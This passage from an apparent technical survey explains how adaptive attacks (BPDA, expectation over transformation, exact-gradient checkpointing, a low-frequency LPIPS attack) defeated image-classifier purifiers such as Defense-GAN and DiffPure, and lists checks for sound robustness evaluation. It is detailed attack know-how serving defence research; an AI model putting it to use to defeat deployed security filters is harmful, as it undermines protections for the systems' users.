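Defense-GAN takes 200 gradient steps from each of 10 random starting points to find the generator output G(z) closest to the input x', then gives the classifier that output instead of x'. Because the generator was trained only on clean images, it should be able to reproduce a digit without the attacker's change.

Defense-GAN depends partly on ending its search before it finds the best match. On MNIST, with a classifier that the attacker could query but not inspect, accuracy under the fast gradient sign method rose from 79.6% with 25 search steps to 93.3% with 400, then fell to 90.8% with 1,600. Accuracy without an attack kept rising, to 99.6%. Samangouei and colleagues explain that a long search starts to reproduce the adversarial noise as well as the digit.

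They also expected the search to stop white-box attacks. To compute the exact gradient, an attacker has to trace how x' affects all 200 steps. The effect of x' on an early step passes through nearly 200 later ones. If each later step enlarged that effect by 10%, it would grow by a factor of almost 200 million and outweigh everything else.

As supporting evidence, Samangouei and colleagues cite one classifier's accuracy under a white-box fast gradient sign attack, which was 94.7% with 25 search steps and 98.8% with 200. But a short search also reproduces clean digits badly. Without any attack, another of their classifiers was 92.7% accurate with 25 steps and 98.6% with 200, so most of the first classifier's improvement may be unrelated to the attack.

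In the Defense-GAN paper, four MNIST classifiers protected by Defense-GAN stayed between 91.6% and 98.9% accurate under a white-box CW attack. According to Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, the attack worked by unrolling Defense-GAN's search, and it misled the most vulnerable model in the paper only 30% of the time. Its settings were also poor, with a single c of 100 and only 100 iterations. Even without Defense-GAN, two of the four classifiers kept more than 12% accuracy under this attack. Both figures should have been 0%, because CW has no distortion limit.

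### Searching over the generator's inputs

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner avoided the search by changing what the attack optimises. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave any image that the generator can produce unchanged, because that image is its own closest match. The attacker can therefore consider only images of the form x' = G(z) and minimise over z:

‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · f(G(z))

This is reparameterisation, a change of variables like CW's tanh substitution. The gradient passes through the generator once instead of 200 times, so it neither vanishes nor explodes.

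In the toy example, the purifier leaves an image unchanged if its second pixel is 0.5, so G(z) = (z, 0.5). Minimising over z gives z = 0.833 and a distance of 0.333. This is the best possible result, and BPDA with the identity did not find it.

On MNIST, the attack started from the generator's closest match to x and ran for 50,000 iterations, in under a minute per image. It found an adversarial example every time. The mean L2 distortion was about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the undefended classifier, an increase of 1.46 times. (The paper divides its MNIST distances by the 784 pixels, so it prints 0.0027 and 0.0019. It does not use this convention for ImageNet.)

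These examples do not fool the real Defense-GAN. Its search starts from random points and stops after a fixed number of steps, so it returns an image near G(z) instead of G(z) itself. The attack had stopped close to the decision boundary, so a small error in the search is enough to restore the correct class.

To attack the real system, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner went back to BPDA with CW's L2 penalty. The attack left the defence with 55% accuracy at a normalised limit of 0.0051, an L2 distortion of 4.0. That limit is large enough to turn sixteen black pixels fully white, so the attack's failure on more than half the images suggested that either the defence was strong or the attack was weak.

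*The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017, revised 2019) showed that the earlier attack was at fault. Its new attack returned to searching over z but allowed for errors in Defense-GAN's search. At each step, it added random noise of a fixed length σ to G(z) and averaged the CW margin loss on the noisy image over 100 draws of the noise. The attack then had to find an image whose neighbours were mostly misclassified too, so it mattered less which neighbour Defense-GAN's search returned. A positive κ serves a similar purpose, but it requires the wrong class to lead by a margin at only one image.

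With σ = 0.5 and the same L2 limit of 4.0, accuracy fell from 55% to 3% for a version of Defense-GAN that takes 20,000 search steps, as in the BPDA attack. Reconstructions vary more from run to run with the original 200 steps, so Jalal and colleagues tried values of σ from 1 to 3.5 for each image and reduced accuracy to 5%.

### What Defense-GAN means for the manifold argument

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples on the manifold that Defense-GAN projects onto, at less than 1.5 times the usual distance. Even a perfect projection would therefore add little robustness. Defense-GAN itself resisted these examples because its projection was inaccurate, whereas the manifold argument predicts that accurate projection provides the robustness.

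The result is limited because a generator's outputs only approximate real digits, and some may be malformed shapes that no one would write. Restricting the attacker to the manifold did increase the distortion, which fits Stutz and colleagues' finding that adversarial examples on the manifold need larger changes. The argument is therefore partly right, but it assumes that the classifier is reliable enough on natural-looking images, which it isn't.

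If the classifier makes mistakes on the manifold, the remedy has to involve the classifier. Jalal and colleagues searched a generator for pairs of similar images that the classifier treated differently, and used them alongside ordinary adversarial training. Accuracy on MNIST at an L2 limit of 1.5 rose from 89.9% to 96.3%. They tested only with PGD, so the true figure may be lower.

### Compression models

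A newer version of the manifold argument concerns how realistic the purified image looks. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) used image compressors as purifiers on ImageNet. A compressor encodes the picture in fewer bits and then reconstructs it. Some are designed only to match the original closely. Others are also designed for realism, meaning that their reconstructions as a group should resemble natural photographs. A realistic compressor may replace the exact texture of a tree's leaves with a plausible one.

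Räber and colleagues attacked the compressors with PGD instead of CW. The table gives a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy, in per cent, after ten steps at an L∞ limit of 4/255. HiFiC is a realistic counterpart to Hyperprior, and CRDR has an adjustable level of realism. For the last column, they trained a network to imitate each compressor and used that network's gradient in BPDA.

| Compressor | Clean | Blind | Gradient through the compressor | BPDA, identity | BPDA, trained network |
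|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7 | 48.8 | 78.8 | 10.9 | 1.0 |
| HiFiC | 61.5 | 59.5 | 11.8 | 44.7 | 24.0 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0 | 44.9 | 16.3 | 39.4 | 29.0 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7 | 59.8 | 35.9 | 56.4 | 47.6 |
| JPEG | 70.3 | 65.7 | 8.7 | 18.7 | 5.2 |

No single way of computing the gradient is best for every compressor. Hyperprior seems completely robust to an attack that uses its own gradient, and replacing that gradient with random numbers makes almost no difference, but BPDA with a trained network reduces Hyperprior's accuracy to 1%. HiFiC and CRDR are most vulnerable to attacks that use their own gradients, and BPDA with the identity makes HiFiC look nearly four times as accurate as it is. A tester should therefore run all three attacks and count an image as correct only if it is classified correctly under each of them.

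The realistic compressors did better against the strongest attack in each case. HiFiC's accuracy was 11.8% and Hyperprior's was 1.0%. Ten attack steps were far too few for CRDR. With 400 steps on a sample of 5,000 images, its accuracy fell to 19.2% at high realism and 7.7% at low realism. The high-realism version's higher clean accuracy explains only part of this gap, because that version also keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy (31%, compared with 17% for the low-realism version).

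Räber and colleagues conclude that realism itself provides robustness and that obfuscated gradients do not explain the result. They measured how much the loss varies around an adversarial example, since a rough loss surface is hard for gradient descent to follow. The standard deviation was 0.33 at low realism, 0.32 at high realism and 0.05 for the classifier alone. This is good evidence that realism doesn't make the gradients worse. But both versions have a much rougher surface than the bare classifier, so a better attack could lower the measured robustness of both.

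The practical benefit is doubtful as well. Räber and colleagues compare CRDR's 35.9% accuracy with 33.2% and 28.0% for two adversarially trained classifiers, but all these figures come from ten-step attacks, and CRDR loses nearly half its accuracy when the attack runs longer. They also put CRDR in front of 11 of the most robust published classifiers, and it lowered the accuracy of every one.

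## Random purifiers and diffusion models

Many purifiers add noise or make other random choices, so the same input can produce a different output each time. An altered image may fool the system on one submission and fail on the next. CW's search does not account for this, because it treats every x' as either a success or a failure.

### What randomness does to CW

In the two-pixel example, the defender chooses with equal probability between purifier A, which resets the second pixel, and purifier B, which resets the first. The purified margin is 1 − 3δ₁ with A and 1 − 4δ₂ with B. The change (0.2, 0.25) always defeats B and never defeats A, so each check of this change has a 50% chance of recording a success.

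In Carlini's code, one successful iteration makes the whole run count as a success. Suppose the system misclassifies each image in a run on 1% of random draws. Over 1,000 iterations, the chance of at least one success is 99.996%. The search then lowers c when it should raise it, and the code stores the lucky image as its best result. If the tester submits that image again, the system has a 99% chance of classifying it correctly.

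Even a clean image can produce a false success. If a purifier causes the unaltered image to be misclassified on 10% of draws, there is a 90% chance of at least one misclassification in the first 22 iterations, when x' has barely moved. The attack will then report a distortion close to zero.

A program that checks only once, at the end of each run, can make the opposite error. An x' that fools the system on 80% of draws fails one check in five, and when it does, the binary search rules out that c and all smaller values.

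### Averaging over the draws

Expectation over transformation, or EOT, replaces the loss on one draw with its average over all of them. If r stands for the purifier's random choices, the CW objective becomes:

minimise ‖x' − x‖₂² + c · E[f(Pᵣ(x'))]

Nobody can compute this average exactly for a complicated purifier, so the attack estimates its gradient from K fresh draws at every iteration:

∇E[f(Pᵣ(x'))] ≈ (1/K) · Σₖ ∇f(Pᵣₖ(x'))

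The gradient from one draw is correct on average but noisy. Averaging 20 draws reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, and takes 20 times as much computation.

In the two-pixel example, the average loss is half of max(1 − 3δ₁, 0) plus half of max(1 − 4δ₂, 0). At c = 0.3 the minimum is at (0.225, 0.25), which beats B but not A. Once c reaches 4/9, the minimum is at (0.333, 0.25), which beats both.

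Some attacks average the logits before computing the loss, as in the formula given by Du, Hill and Cai (2026) in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. The order matters with CW's margin loss. Suppose two draws give margins of 1 and −3. The averaged logits have a margin of −1, so the loss is already zero at κ = 0, although the system still classifies the image correctly on the first draw. Averaging the losses instead gives 0.5, so the attack keeps working on the draw that is still classified correctly.

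EOT broke a defence for ImageNet classifiers that resizes each picture by a random amount and pads it at random. The defence's designers had attacked it with a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy. Their adversarial examples worked on those patterns but often failed on new ones. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner drew new patterns throughout the attack and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials. Averaging over random patterns was enough because resizing takes little compute and has a usable gradient.

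### Deciding when an attack has succeeded

If a classifier labels a randomly purified image correctly 90% of the time, ten independent purifications of that image will all be labelled correctly only 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the time. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly needs only one mistake. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) point out in *DiffBreak* that a login system may block someone after ten attempts, but a spam filter often has no such limit.

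Real errors are less evenly spread than in this calculation. In Collaert and colleagues' tests with a diffusion purifier, clean CIFAR-10 images were classified correctly on 89.99% of draws, and 73.69% of the images were classified correctly on all ten. If every image had the same error rate, only about 35% would have been correct all ten times, so most of the errors must come from a minority of difficult images. The 73.69% is also the proper baseline for an attack that needs one success in ten draws, because the other 26% of images are misclassified at least once without any attack.

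A defender can instead purify the image several times and take a majority vote. If each vote is right 90% of the time, at least six out of ten will be right 99.8% of the time. If an attack has reduced the rate per vote to 40%, at least six will be right only 17% of the time. Voting therefore improves accuracy on images that are usually classified correctly after a single purification, but reduces it on those that are usually misclassified. It also multiplies the computation needed for every classification by the number of votes.

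A tester should choose one of these criteria before the attack starts, because the same adversarial examples can give very different figures. For the majority criterion, a workable procedure is:

1. Compute each gradient from fresh draws.
2. At the end of each run, purify x' another 20 times. Count the run as a success only if the system is wrong on more than half of these draws, and use that verdict to update c and the best result.
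3. When the search is over, purify the chosen image 50 more times and report the result of those draws only.
4. Repeat step 3 with the clean image.

Step 3 needs new random draws because the search tends to select images that did well in step 2 by luck. Du and colleagues also separate the attack from the final check. In one experiment, they attacked the same 60 images three times. When they checked each image with one purification, accuracy ranged from 48.3% to 58.3% across the three attacks. With 50 purifications per image, it ranged from 55.0% to 58.3%. Checking saved images is also much faster than repeating the attack. For one purifier, it took 27 seconds per image instead of 13 minutes.

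### How DiffPure works

DiffPure is the purifier on which researchers have tested most of these methods. Nie, Guo and colleagues, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, built it in 2022 from a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. The first step mixes the input with random noise ε:

x(t*) = √α(t*) · x' + √(1 − α(t*)) · ε

The time t* runs from 0 to 1, and α(t*) falls from 1 towards 0 as t* grows. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure uses t* = 0.1 against L∞ attacks, or 100 steps of a 1,000-step noise schedule. At that point, the usual schedule multiplies the image by about 0.95 and the noise by about 0.32. Diffusion models normally scale pixels to between −1 and 1, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 of the 255 levels, compared with the usual attack limit of 8.

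The purifier then removes the noise in about 100 small steps. In the version with discrete steps, each one computes:

xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · (xₜ − (1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ, t)) + σₜ · z

Here ε_θ(xₜ, t) is the network's estimate of the noise in the current image, αₜ sets the amount of noise for step t, and ᾱₜ is the product of these values up to t. The step subtracts a small part of the estimated noise, rescales the image and adds a little fresh noise z. After the last step, the image goes to an ordinary classifier.

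Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise can only bring the distribution of adversarial images closer to that of clean ones. But too much noise destroys the content of the image, so t* has to be a compromise. The theorem doesn't apply to individual images and covers only the noising step, so an attacker can still look for changes that survive the noise and mislead the denoising network.

### Why BPDA is weak here

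The obvious attack is PGD or CW with EOT and a gradient through all 100 denoising steps. Ordinary backpropagation stores the network's activations at every step, which soon exceeds GPU memory. Early tests therefore used BPDA with the identity, which needs no gradient through the purifier. DiffPure had 81.4% robust accuracy in that test on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 8/255.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, describe this attack as ineffective against diffusion purifiers. BPDA approximates the purifier with the identity, so it treats every small change as if it survived, but the denoiser erases most of them. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, say that a better approximation of the whole sampling process is hard to find.

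A fixed distortion limit makes this worse. In the two-pixel example, BPDA needed a distortion of 0.556 where 0.333 was enough, so at any limit between the two, BPDA fails and a correct gradient succeeds. Du and colleagues measured a similar gap on DiffPure. With 20 draws per gradient, DiffPure kept 86.08% accuracy against BPDA and 41.76% against the exact gradient.

### Better gradients for DiffPure

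Nie and colleagues knew that BPDA might be too weak, so they used the adjoint method. It treats denoising as a continuous process and computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards from the purified image. Its memory use does not grow with the number of steps. Against AutoAttack with these gradients, their defence kept 70.64% accuracy, 5.4 points more than the best adversarially trained classifier they listed with the same architecture and no extra data.

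The adjoint gradient is exact only if the numerical solver is exact. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead computed the attack's gradient through a "surrogate process", which removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps so that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients.

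The exact gradient is also within reach, by a method called checkpointing:

1. Run the purifier forwards and save the image and the random noise at each step, but none of the network's internal results.
2. Go to the last step and run it again from its saved image, this time keeping the internal results.
3. Use them to carry the gradient back across that one step, then delete them.
4. Repeat for the step before, until the gradient reaches x'.

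Only one step's internal results are in memory at any time. Du and colleagues found that this roughly doubled the running time, while ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory after 150 steps of a different purifier.

Kang and colleagues were the first to use checkpointing against diffusion purifiers. Their attack, DiffAttack, also adds a loss term, because they feared that the gradient would vanish across thousands of network layers. The term pushes the partly denoised image away from the noised image at the same time step, which gives the attack a signal at intermediate steps as well as at the classifier. DiffAttack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%.

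That figure may be too low for the attack as they ran it. When Du and colleagues ran DiffAttack's code and evaluated the saved images over 50 purifications, accuracy was 61.57%. They explain that counting the first lucky draw as a success overstates an attack's strength. Their own exact-gradient attack, which avoids this problem, still reduced accuracy to 41.76%.

Earlier tests usually purified the final image once. DiffHammer (2024) purifies it ten times and counts it as robust only if the system is right every time. By that standard, it reports 22.66% robustness for DiffPure. The attack also tries to separate the random purifications it can beat from those it can't, so that the second group doesn't misdirect the gradient.

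Kassis and colleagues then found faults in the gradient code of the earlier attacks, including DiffHammer's. Some programs rounded the time steps differently in the backward pass, so they evaluated the network at slightly different times. Others used too few random draws, or left out part of the gradient when the purifier used the original input during denoising. With corrected code, a standard attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 17.19% over ten purifications and 39.45% by majority vote.

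All the results in the table are for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 8/255, though the classifiers and test images differ somewhat.

| Test of DiffPure | Gradient | Criterion | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | BPDA | One purification | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | One purification | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | One purification | 46.84% |
| Kang and colleagues | Checkpointing, with extra loss | One purification | 46.88% |
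| DiffHammer's designers | Faulty surrogate | Right all ten times | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Checkpointing, corrected | Right all ten times | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Checkpointing, corrected | Majority of ten | 39.45% |
| Du and colleagues | Checkpointing | Average of 50 | 41.76% |

DiffPure's reported robust accuracy fell from 81% to 17% for two reasons. Better gradients account for the fall from 81% to about 40%. The rest comes from the stricter criterion, since Kassis and colleagues' two figures are for the same attack. A fair comparison for the 17% is a clean accuracy that also requires ten correct answers.

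The special-purpose losses seem to have contributed little. With corrected gradients, Kassis and colleagues measured the same majority-vote accuracy on DiffPure with or without DiffAttack's extra term. On one ImageNet classifier, the term weakened the attack, leaving 42.21% accuracy instead of 32.81%. DiffHammer's method lowered DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy by 1.17 points, or three images out of 256.

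Kassis and colleagues explain the success of plain gradients with a theorem that an attack through the purifier in effect adjusts the denoising network's parameters. Those parameters are fixed, so I read the theorem as a claim about inputs. By choosing x', the attacker chooses the denoiser's input at every step and can steer its output. That is enough to undermine the idea that the purifier must return a natural image of the right class.

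### Why PGD replaced CW

Nearly all of these tests use PGD or one of its descendants. The main reason is cost. Take a version of CW with nine values of c and only 1,000 iterations for each, a tenth of Carlini's default. With 20 draws per gradient and 100 denoising steps per draw, one image needs:

9 × 1,000 × 20 × 100 = 18,000,000 denoiser passes

Lee and Kim's PGD attack uses 200 iterations and 20 draws. With the full 100 denoising steps, that comes to:

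200 × 20 × 100 = 400,000 denoiser passes

At 1,000 forward passes a second, CW would take five hours per image and PGD less than seven minutes. For the usual sample of 512 images, CW would take 107 days and PGD about two and a half. These estimates exclude backward passes, and checkpointing would increase both.

The factor of 45 comes entirely from the number of iterations, so it doesn't count against CW's loss. PGD can use the same margin loss, which Kang and colleagues list among the standard choices. CW's minimum-distortion search is also poorly suited to random purifiers because it looks for an image right at the decision boundary, where success depends on the random draw. PGD can use the whole distortion limit to move further past the boundary, so the purifier fails on more draws.

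A tester who needs a minimum distance can run PGD with EOT at several distance limits and take the smallest at which most draws fail. Testing seven limits would take 2.8 million passes, less than a sixth of the number for CW.

Lee and Kim also recommend PGD over AutoAttack. In their test with surrogate gradients, DiffPure was 63.60% accurate under AutoAttack, almost 17 points more than under PGD. This gap may depend on the details of the test. Using exact gradients and 20 draws, Du and colleagues got 42.75% under APGD, the main part of AutoAttack, and 41.76% under PGD. APGD probably needs more draws than PGD because noise in the loss can cause errors in its step-size checks.

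Either attack can also stop too early. Lin and colleagues differentiated exactly through several purifiers for web pages used by AI agents. They then extended the attack to 180 iterations on 20 pages and added an APGD run. Accuracy fell a further 2.5 points with one purifier and a further 15 with a second.

### The low-frequency attack

DiffPure with majority voting still had about 40% accuracy, so Kassis and colleagues designed an attack with a different limit on how the image could be changed. PGD changes each pixel separately and often produces speckled patterns, which the denoiser tends to remove along with the noise that DiffPure adds. Natural images are full of smooth variations in colour and brightness, so the denoiser is more likely to preserve a smooth change.

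The attack produces smooth changes by passing the image through a chain of filters. A filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and here every pixel has its own weights, which the attack learns. It also learns a direct change δ, which goes through the same filters. With x' as the output of the chain, the objective is:

minimise loss(P(x')) + c · max(LPIPS(x, x') − 0.05, 0)

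LPIPS is a perceptual distance that compares two images by a neural network's internal responses to them. It is meant to match human judgements of similarity better than L2 does.

This objective swaps the roles of CW's two terms. CW minimises the distance and adds a penalty until the image fools the classifier. The low-frequency attack minimises the classifier's loss and adds a penalty when the distance exceeds 0.05. Below that limit the penalty is zero, so the objective does not reward making the change any smaller. Raising c favours similarity here, rather than misclassification as in CW. The low-frequency attack is therefore a fixed-budget attack written with a penalty, and its results do not measure the smallest change that works.

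Like CW, it replaces a hard constraint with a weighted sum, uses a cut-off to remove the penalty once its condition holds, and searches over other variables instead of the pixels.

With 128 draws for each gradient and each vote, the attack reduced DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.19% to 2.73% or 3.13%, depending on the classifier. It reduced accuracy to 0% on three ImageNet classifiers. An adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure did no better, with an accuracy of 0.78%.

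These figures aren't directly comparable with those at an L∞ limit, because the LPIPS limit may allow a larger change. When Wang and colleagues attacked ImageNet pictures at an L∞ limit of 4/255, the LPIPS distance was 0.0258, about half of what the low-frequency attack is allowed. When they limited both attacks to that distance and tested them on purifiers the attacker did not have, their own attack was more effective. The low-frequency attack still shows that DiffPure gives little protection against changes that people would hardly notice, by the measure Kassis and colleagues chose.

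### Newer purifiers and their tests

Kassis and colleagues also tested MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising. Its designers had reported 92.67% robust accuracy. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attack has to differentiate it again, which standard software does not do by default. The original attack therefore had no gradient with respect to the input. When Kassis and colleagues restored that gradient, accuracy was 25.78% by majority vote.

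Purifiers published in 2026 come with very uneven tests. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, purify an image by repeatedly moving it towards a target. To build the target, TARO adds a small and a large amount of noise to the current image and denoises both versions. The heavily noised version gives a coarse image u_c, which should contain less of the attack, and the other gives a finer image u_f, which keeps more detail. The target is:

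u_c + γ · (u_f − u_c)

A γ above 1 exaggerates the detail, and 1.5 worked best against L∞ attacks. The basic version with two noise levels kept 88.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with EOT. That attack ran for only 20 iterations and approximated the gradient through the purification loop with a single step. AutoAttack, run through the full loop, reduced accuracy to 71.09% on 128 images, so the approximation accounted for much of the first figure.

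A second version, TARO-2-AA, adds a model of what adversarial changes look like. It kept 87.50% accuracy in the full-loop test and 90.10% under the low-frequency attack, which reduced a version of DiffPure to 0%. If the 90.10% holds up, it is the best result so far for a purifier against that attack, but it comes from 64 images, averaged over three trials. Accuracy was 94.7% when low-frequency examples were made on DiffPure and then tried on TARO-2-AA, so access to TARO-2-AA itself gained the attacker less than five points. The purifier may be strong, or the attack may have had trouble finding a useful gradient through the purifier's loop.

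*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that fills in hidden patches of an image. The purifier adjusts the input until the model reconstructs it well, on the theory that adversarial changes disturb the relations between patches. The best version, also trained with the classifier's loss, kept 62.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with 200 iterations, 20 draws and exact gradients, compared with 42.20% for DiffPure. The new purifier scored 75.83% under AutoAttack, which was again the weaker test.

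The settings are good, but exact gradients may not help much here. As written in the paper, each purification step moves every pixel by a fixed amount, in a direction set by the sign of a gradient. The sign function's derivative is zero everywhere except at its jump. Apart from any clipping, backpropagation therefore passes the classifier's gradient straight to the input, as BPDA with the identity does. A test that replaced the sign with a smooth function on the backward pass would be more convincing.

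*NADD* uses only 38 denoising steps, few enough to compute the exact gradient by differentiating through all of them. Its main test uses 20 draws per gradient, with 200 PGD iterations on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet. *PurSAMERE* instead removes randomness and assumes the attacker knows the random number generator. It reports an average of 66.23% over L∞, L1 and L2 attacks, but its white-box tests estimate the gradient with BPDA, so they may share the weakness that inflated DiffPure's early figures.

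The older BPDA test has also been applied to other kinds of data. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) presents a purifier for systems that detect fake speech. It tests the purifier using BPDA with 20 iterations and 8 draws because full gradients require too much computation. On one detector, the new purifier had a combined error score of 14.17%, compared with 18.33% for DiffPure. BPDA performs badly against DiffPure on images, so neither figure is much evidence of how the purifiers would perform against an attacker with better gradients.

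Limited compute is becoming a weaker excuse for inadequate testing, because a tester who can't run exact gradients can still attack a surrogate purifier. Wang and colleagues used a surrogate with only three denoising steps. Their attack ran for 40 iterations with 5 draws each, a total of 600 denoiser passes per image. They then tried the resulting images on other purifiers, including filters, JPEG compression and several diffusion models, all in front of the same known classifier. At an L∞ limit of 4/255, the attack succeeded on 80.4% of images on average.

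### Whether randomness itself protects

Defenders argue that randomness does more than obstruct gradients. The attacker cannot know the next draw, so one change has to work on most draws and may need to be larger. Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with a version that denoises without adding fresh noise. Without the fresh noise, clean accuracy rose slightly, from 89.02% to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. In Collaert and colleagues' tests, deterministic purifiers also did far worse under DiffHammer than random ones.

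Randomised smoothing also gives this approach a theoretical basis. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, which can guarantee that no small L2 change alters the result. Kassis and colleagues object that the guarantees cover only small distances and need thousands of copies per input.

In the two-pixel example, the benefit of switching at random between A and B depends on how the system is used. If the attacker has to beat both, switching raises the necessary distortion from 0.333, the figure for A alone, to 0.417. But an attacker with ten attempts needs only a change that beats B. This takes a distortion of 0.25 and works at least once with a probability of 99.9%, so the random defence is weaker than A alone against repeated submission.

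Nie and colleagues' comparison is also unclear because they used the adjoint method. The random version may have scored higher partly because its gradients were harder to estimate. Du and colleagues' results for another purifier support this suspicion. That purifier is highly random, taking 1,500 small random steps towards images that a model rates as likely. It had kept 54.90% accuracy under BPDA with EOT, but after Du and colleagues retrained the model with a smoother activation function, an attack using exact gradients reduced its accuracy to 6.08%.

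DiffPure does still seem to provide some robustness within ordinary distance limits. At an L∞ limit of 8/255, the undefended classifier has 0% accuracy, while DiffPure has about 40% under the best attacks that average or vote over many draws. Adversarial training does better, at around 65%. DiffPure compares more favourably on L2, the distance that CW minimises. At a limit of 0.5, Du and colleagues' exact-gradient attack left it 77.65% accurate, close to the 78.32% that Nie and colleagues list for an adversarially trained classifier of the same design. Both figures are upper bounds, and the attack on DiffPure ran for only 100 iterations.

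## Telling a failed attack from a working defence

A purifier may stay accurate under attack because it works or because the attack searched badly, and the accuracy alone does not show which. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list five results that a working attack should never produce. A tester can check for all five on a small sample of images before a full run.

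### Five checks, in order

The first check is to remove the distortion limit, after which the attack should succeed on every image. CW has no such limit, so its ordinary success rate is the result of this check. The CW attack on Defense-GAN fell far short, misleading even the weakest model only 30% of the time. Once the tester has ruled out mistakes in the settings, the most likely cause is a useless gradient.

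The same check with a fixed perturbation limit requires a very large limit. At an L∞ limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can get more than 10% right on ten equally common classes. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020) examined a defence with a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at that limit. Its code squeezed the outputs of several networks into the range from 0 to 1 and then took logarithms twice, which made the gradients numerically unstable. They removed the squeezing and the first logarithm, and attacked with CW's margin loss. At a limit of 0.031, accuracy fell from the reported 57% to below 20%, and restarts and separate runs for each target class brought it under 5%.

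The next check compares an iterative attack with a single gradient step. The iterative attack could take the same step and then improve on it, so if the single step does better, the later steps are moving the search in the wrong direction. The usual comparison is between PGD and the fast gradient sign method at the same perturbation limit. The version for CW takes one gradient step of L2 length ε on each image. If that step fools the system on an image where CW's distance was greater than ε, CW missed a closer adversarial example.

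The third comparison is between white-box and black-box attacks. A white-box attacker can always ignore the extra knowledge, so knowing more should never make the attack weaker. With CW, the tester can compare distances image by image. If a purifier-blind run at some κ finds a closer example than the end-to-end run, the gradient through the purifier is the problem. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training failed a similar comparison in its own paper, with 80% accuracy under the white-box attack but 67% on examples made on a different model.

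It helps to report the blind and adaptive attacks separately. Lin and colleagues found that attacking through the defence lowered accuracy with a simple noise purifier from 39.6% to 12.1%. They took the worse result of the two attacks for each page, so an ineffective adaptive attack would have left accuracy about the same rather than raising it. The large drop shows that the adaptive attack worked.

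A defence can easily pass this check when the black-box attack is weak. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, and attacks that rely on a model's scores or labels do poorly against randomised defences. Adversarial examples made on another purifier are a harder test, since Wang and colleagues found that they transfer well between purifiers.

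The tester can then try random search. If any of 100,000 random changes within the limit fools the system, a gradient attack should have found one too. For CW, the tester can draw the changes from a ball slightly smaller than the distance CW reported for that image. Finding nothing is weak evidence that the attack worked, because random changes rarely fool even an undefended classifier.

Testing a randomized defence requires a control. Tramèr and colleagues tried random changes to the inputs of a complicated, randomized MNIST classifier, and after a few thousand attempts its accuracy was below 50%. But the classifier also got unaltered images wrong on 5% to 10% of draws, so much of the attack's apparent success came from repeated attempts. The tester should submit each clean image as many times as the altered ones.

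The final check is to raise the distortion limit. Every image allowed at ε is also allowed at 2ε, so accuracy must not rise, and a much larger limit should clearly lower it. CW can't fail this check because a tester calculates its whole accuracy curve from one set of distances, and such a curve can only fall or stay flat. The check therefore needs separate PGD or APGD runs at several L2 limits. These runs also test CW, because its distances are too large wherever accuracy under PGD is below CW's curve.

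### The intrinsic dimensionality detector

One case from the 2018 paper fails two of these checks at once. Ma and colleagues had proposed local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, as a way to recognise adversarial examples. It measures how the distances from an input to its nearest neighbours grow:

LID(x) = −( (1/k) · Σᵢ log(rᵢ/rₖ) )⁻¹

Here rᵢ is the distance, in one network layer's activations, from the input to the ith nearest of its k neighbours in a batch of clean images. LID is about 1.7 for four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and about 26 for four at distances 3.7, 3.8, 3.9 and 4. Ma and colleagues found larger LID values for adversarial examples than for clean images, and trained a simple classifier on the values from all layers to tell the two apart.

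They did not intend LID as a defence, but they did argue that it was hard to evade. To test this, they added a penalty to a CW-style attack:

minimise ‖x' − x‖₂² + α · (loss(x') + LID-loss(x'))

The attack had 0% success. It had no distortion limit, so this figure shows only that the search got stuck. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner traced the problem to the neighbours. The formula is differentiable, but its gradient describes the distances to the current k neighbours, and moving the image changes which neighbours are nearest. The resulting images either kept their correct class or were still recognisable as adversarial. (The single weight α on both penalties can't have helped, since it leaves no way to balance one against the other.)

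They dropped the LID penalty altogether and made high-confidence adversarial examples on the classifier alone, minimising L∞ distortion. Within a limit of 0.015, the classifier's accuracy fell to 2%. The detector passed 97% of these examples as benign, compared with 98% of unaltered test images. (The paper's summary table gives 5% accuracy at a limit of 0.031 instead.)

An attacker unaware of the detector did far better than one who tried to evade it. Ma and colleagues had trained one of the detectors on ordinary CW examples, which lie close to the decision boundary. That detector had probably learned to recognise examples near the boundary rather than adversarial examples in general.

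### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

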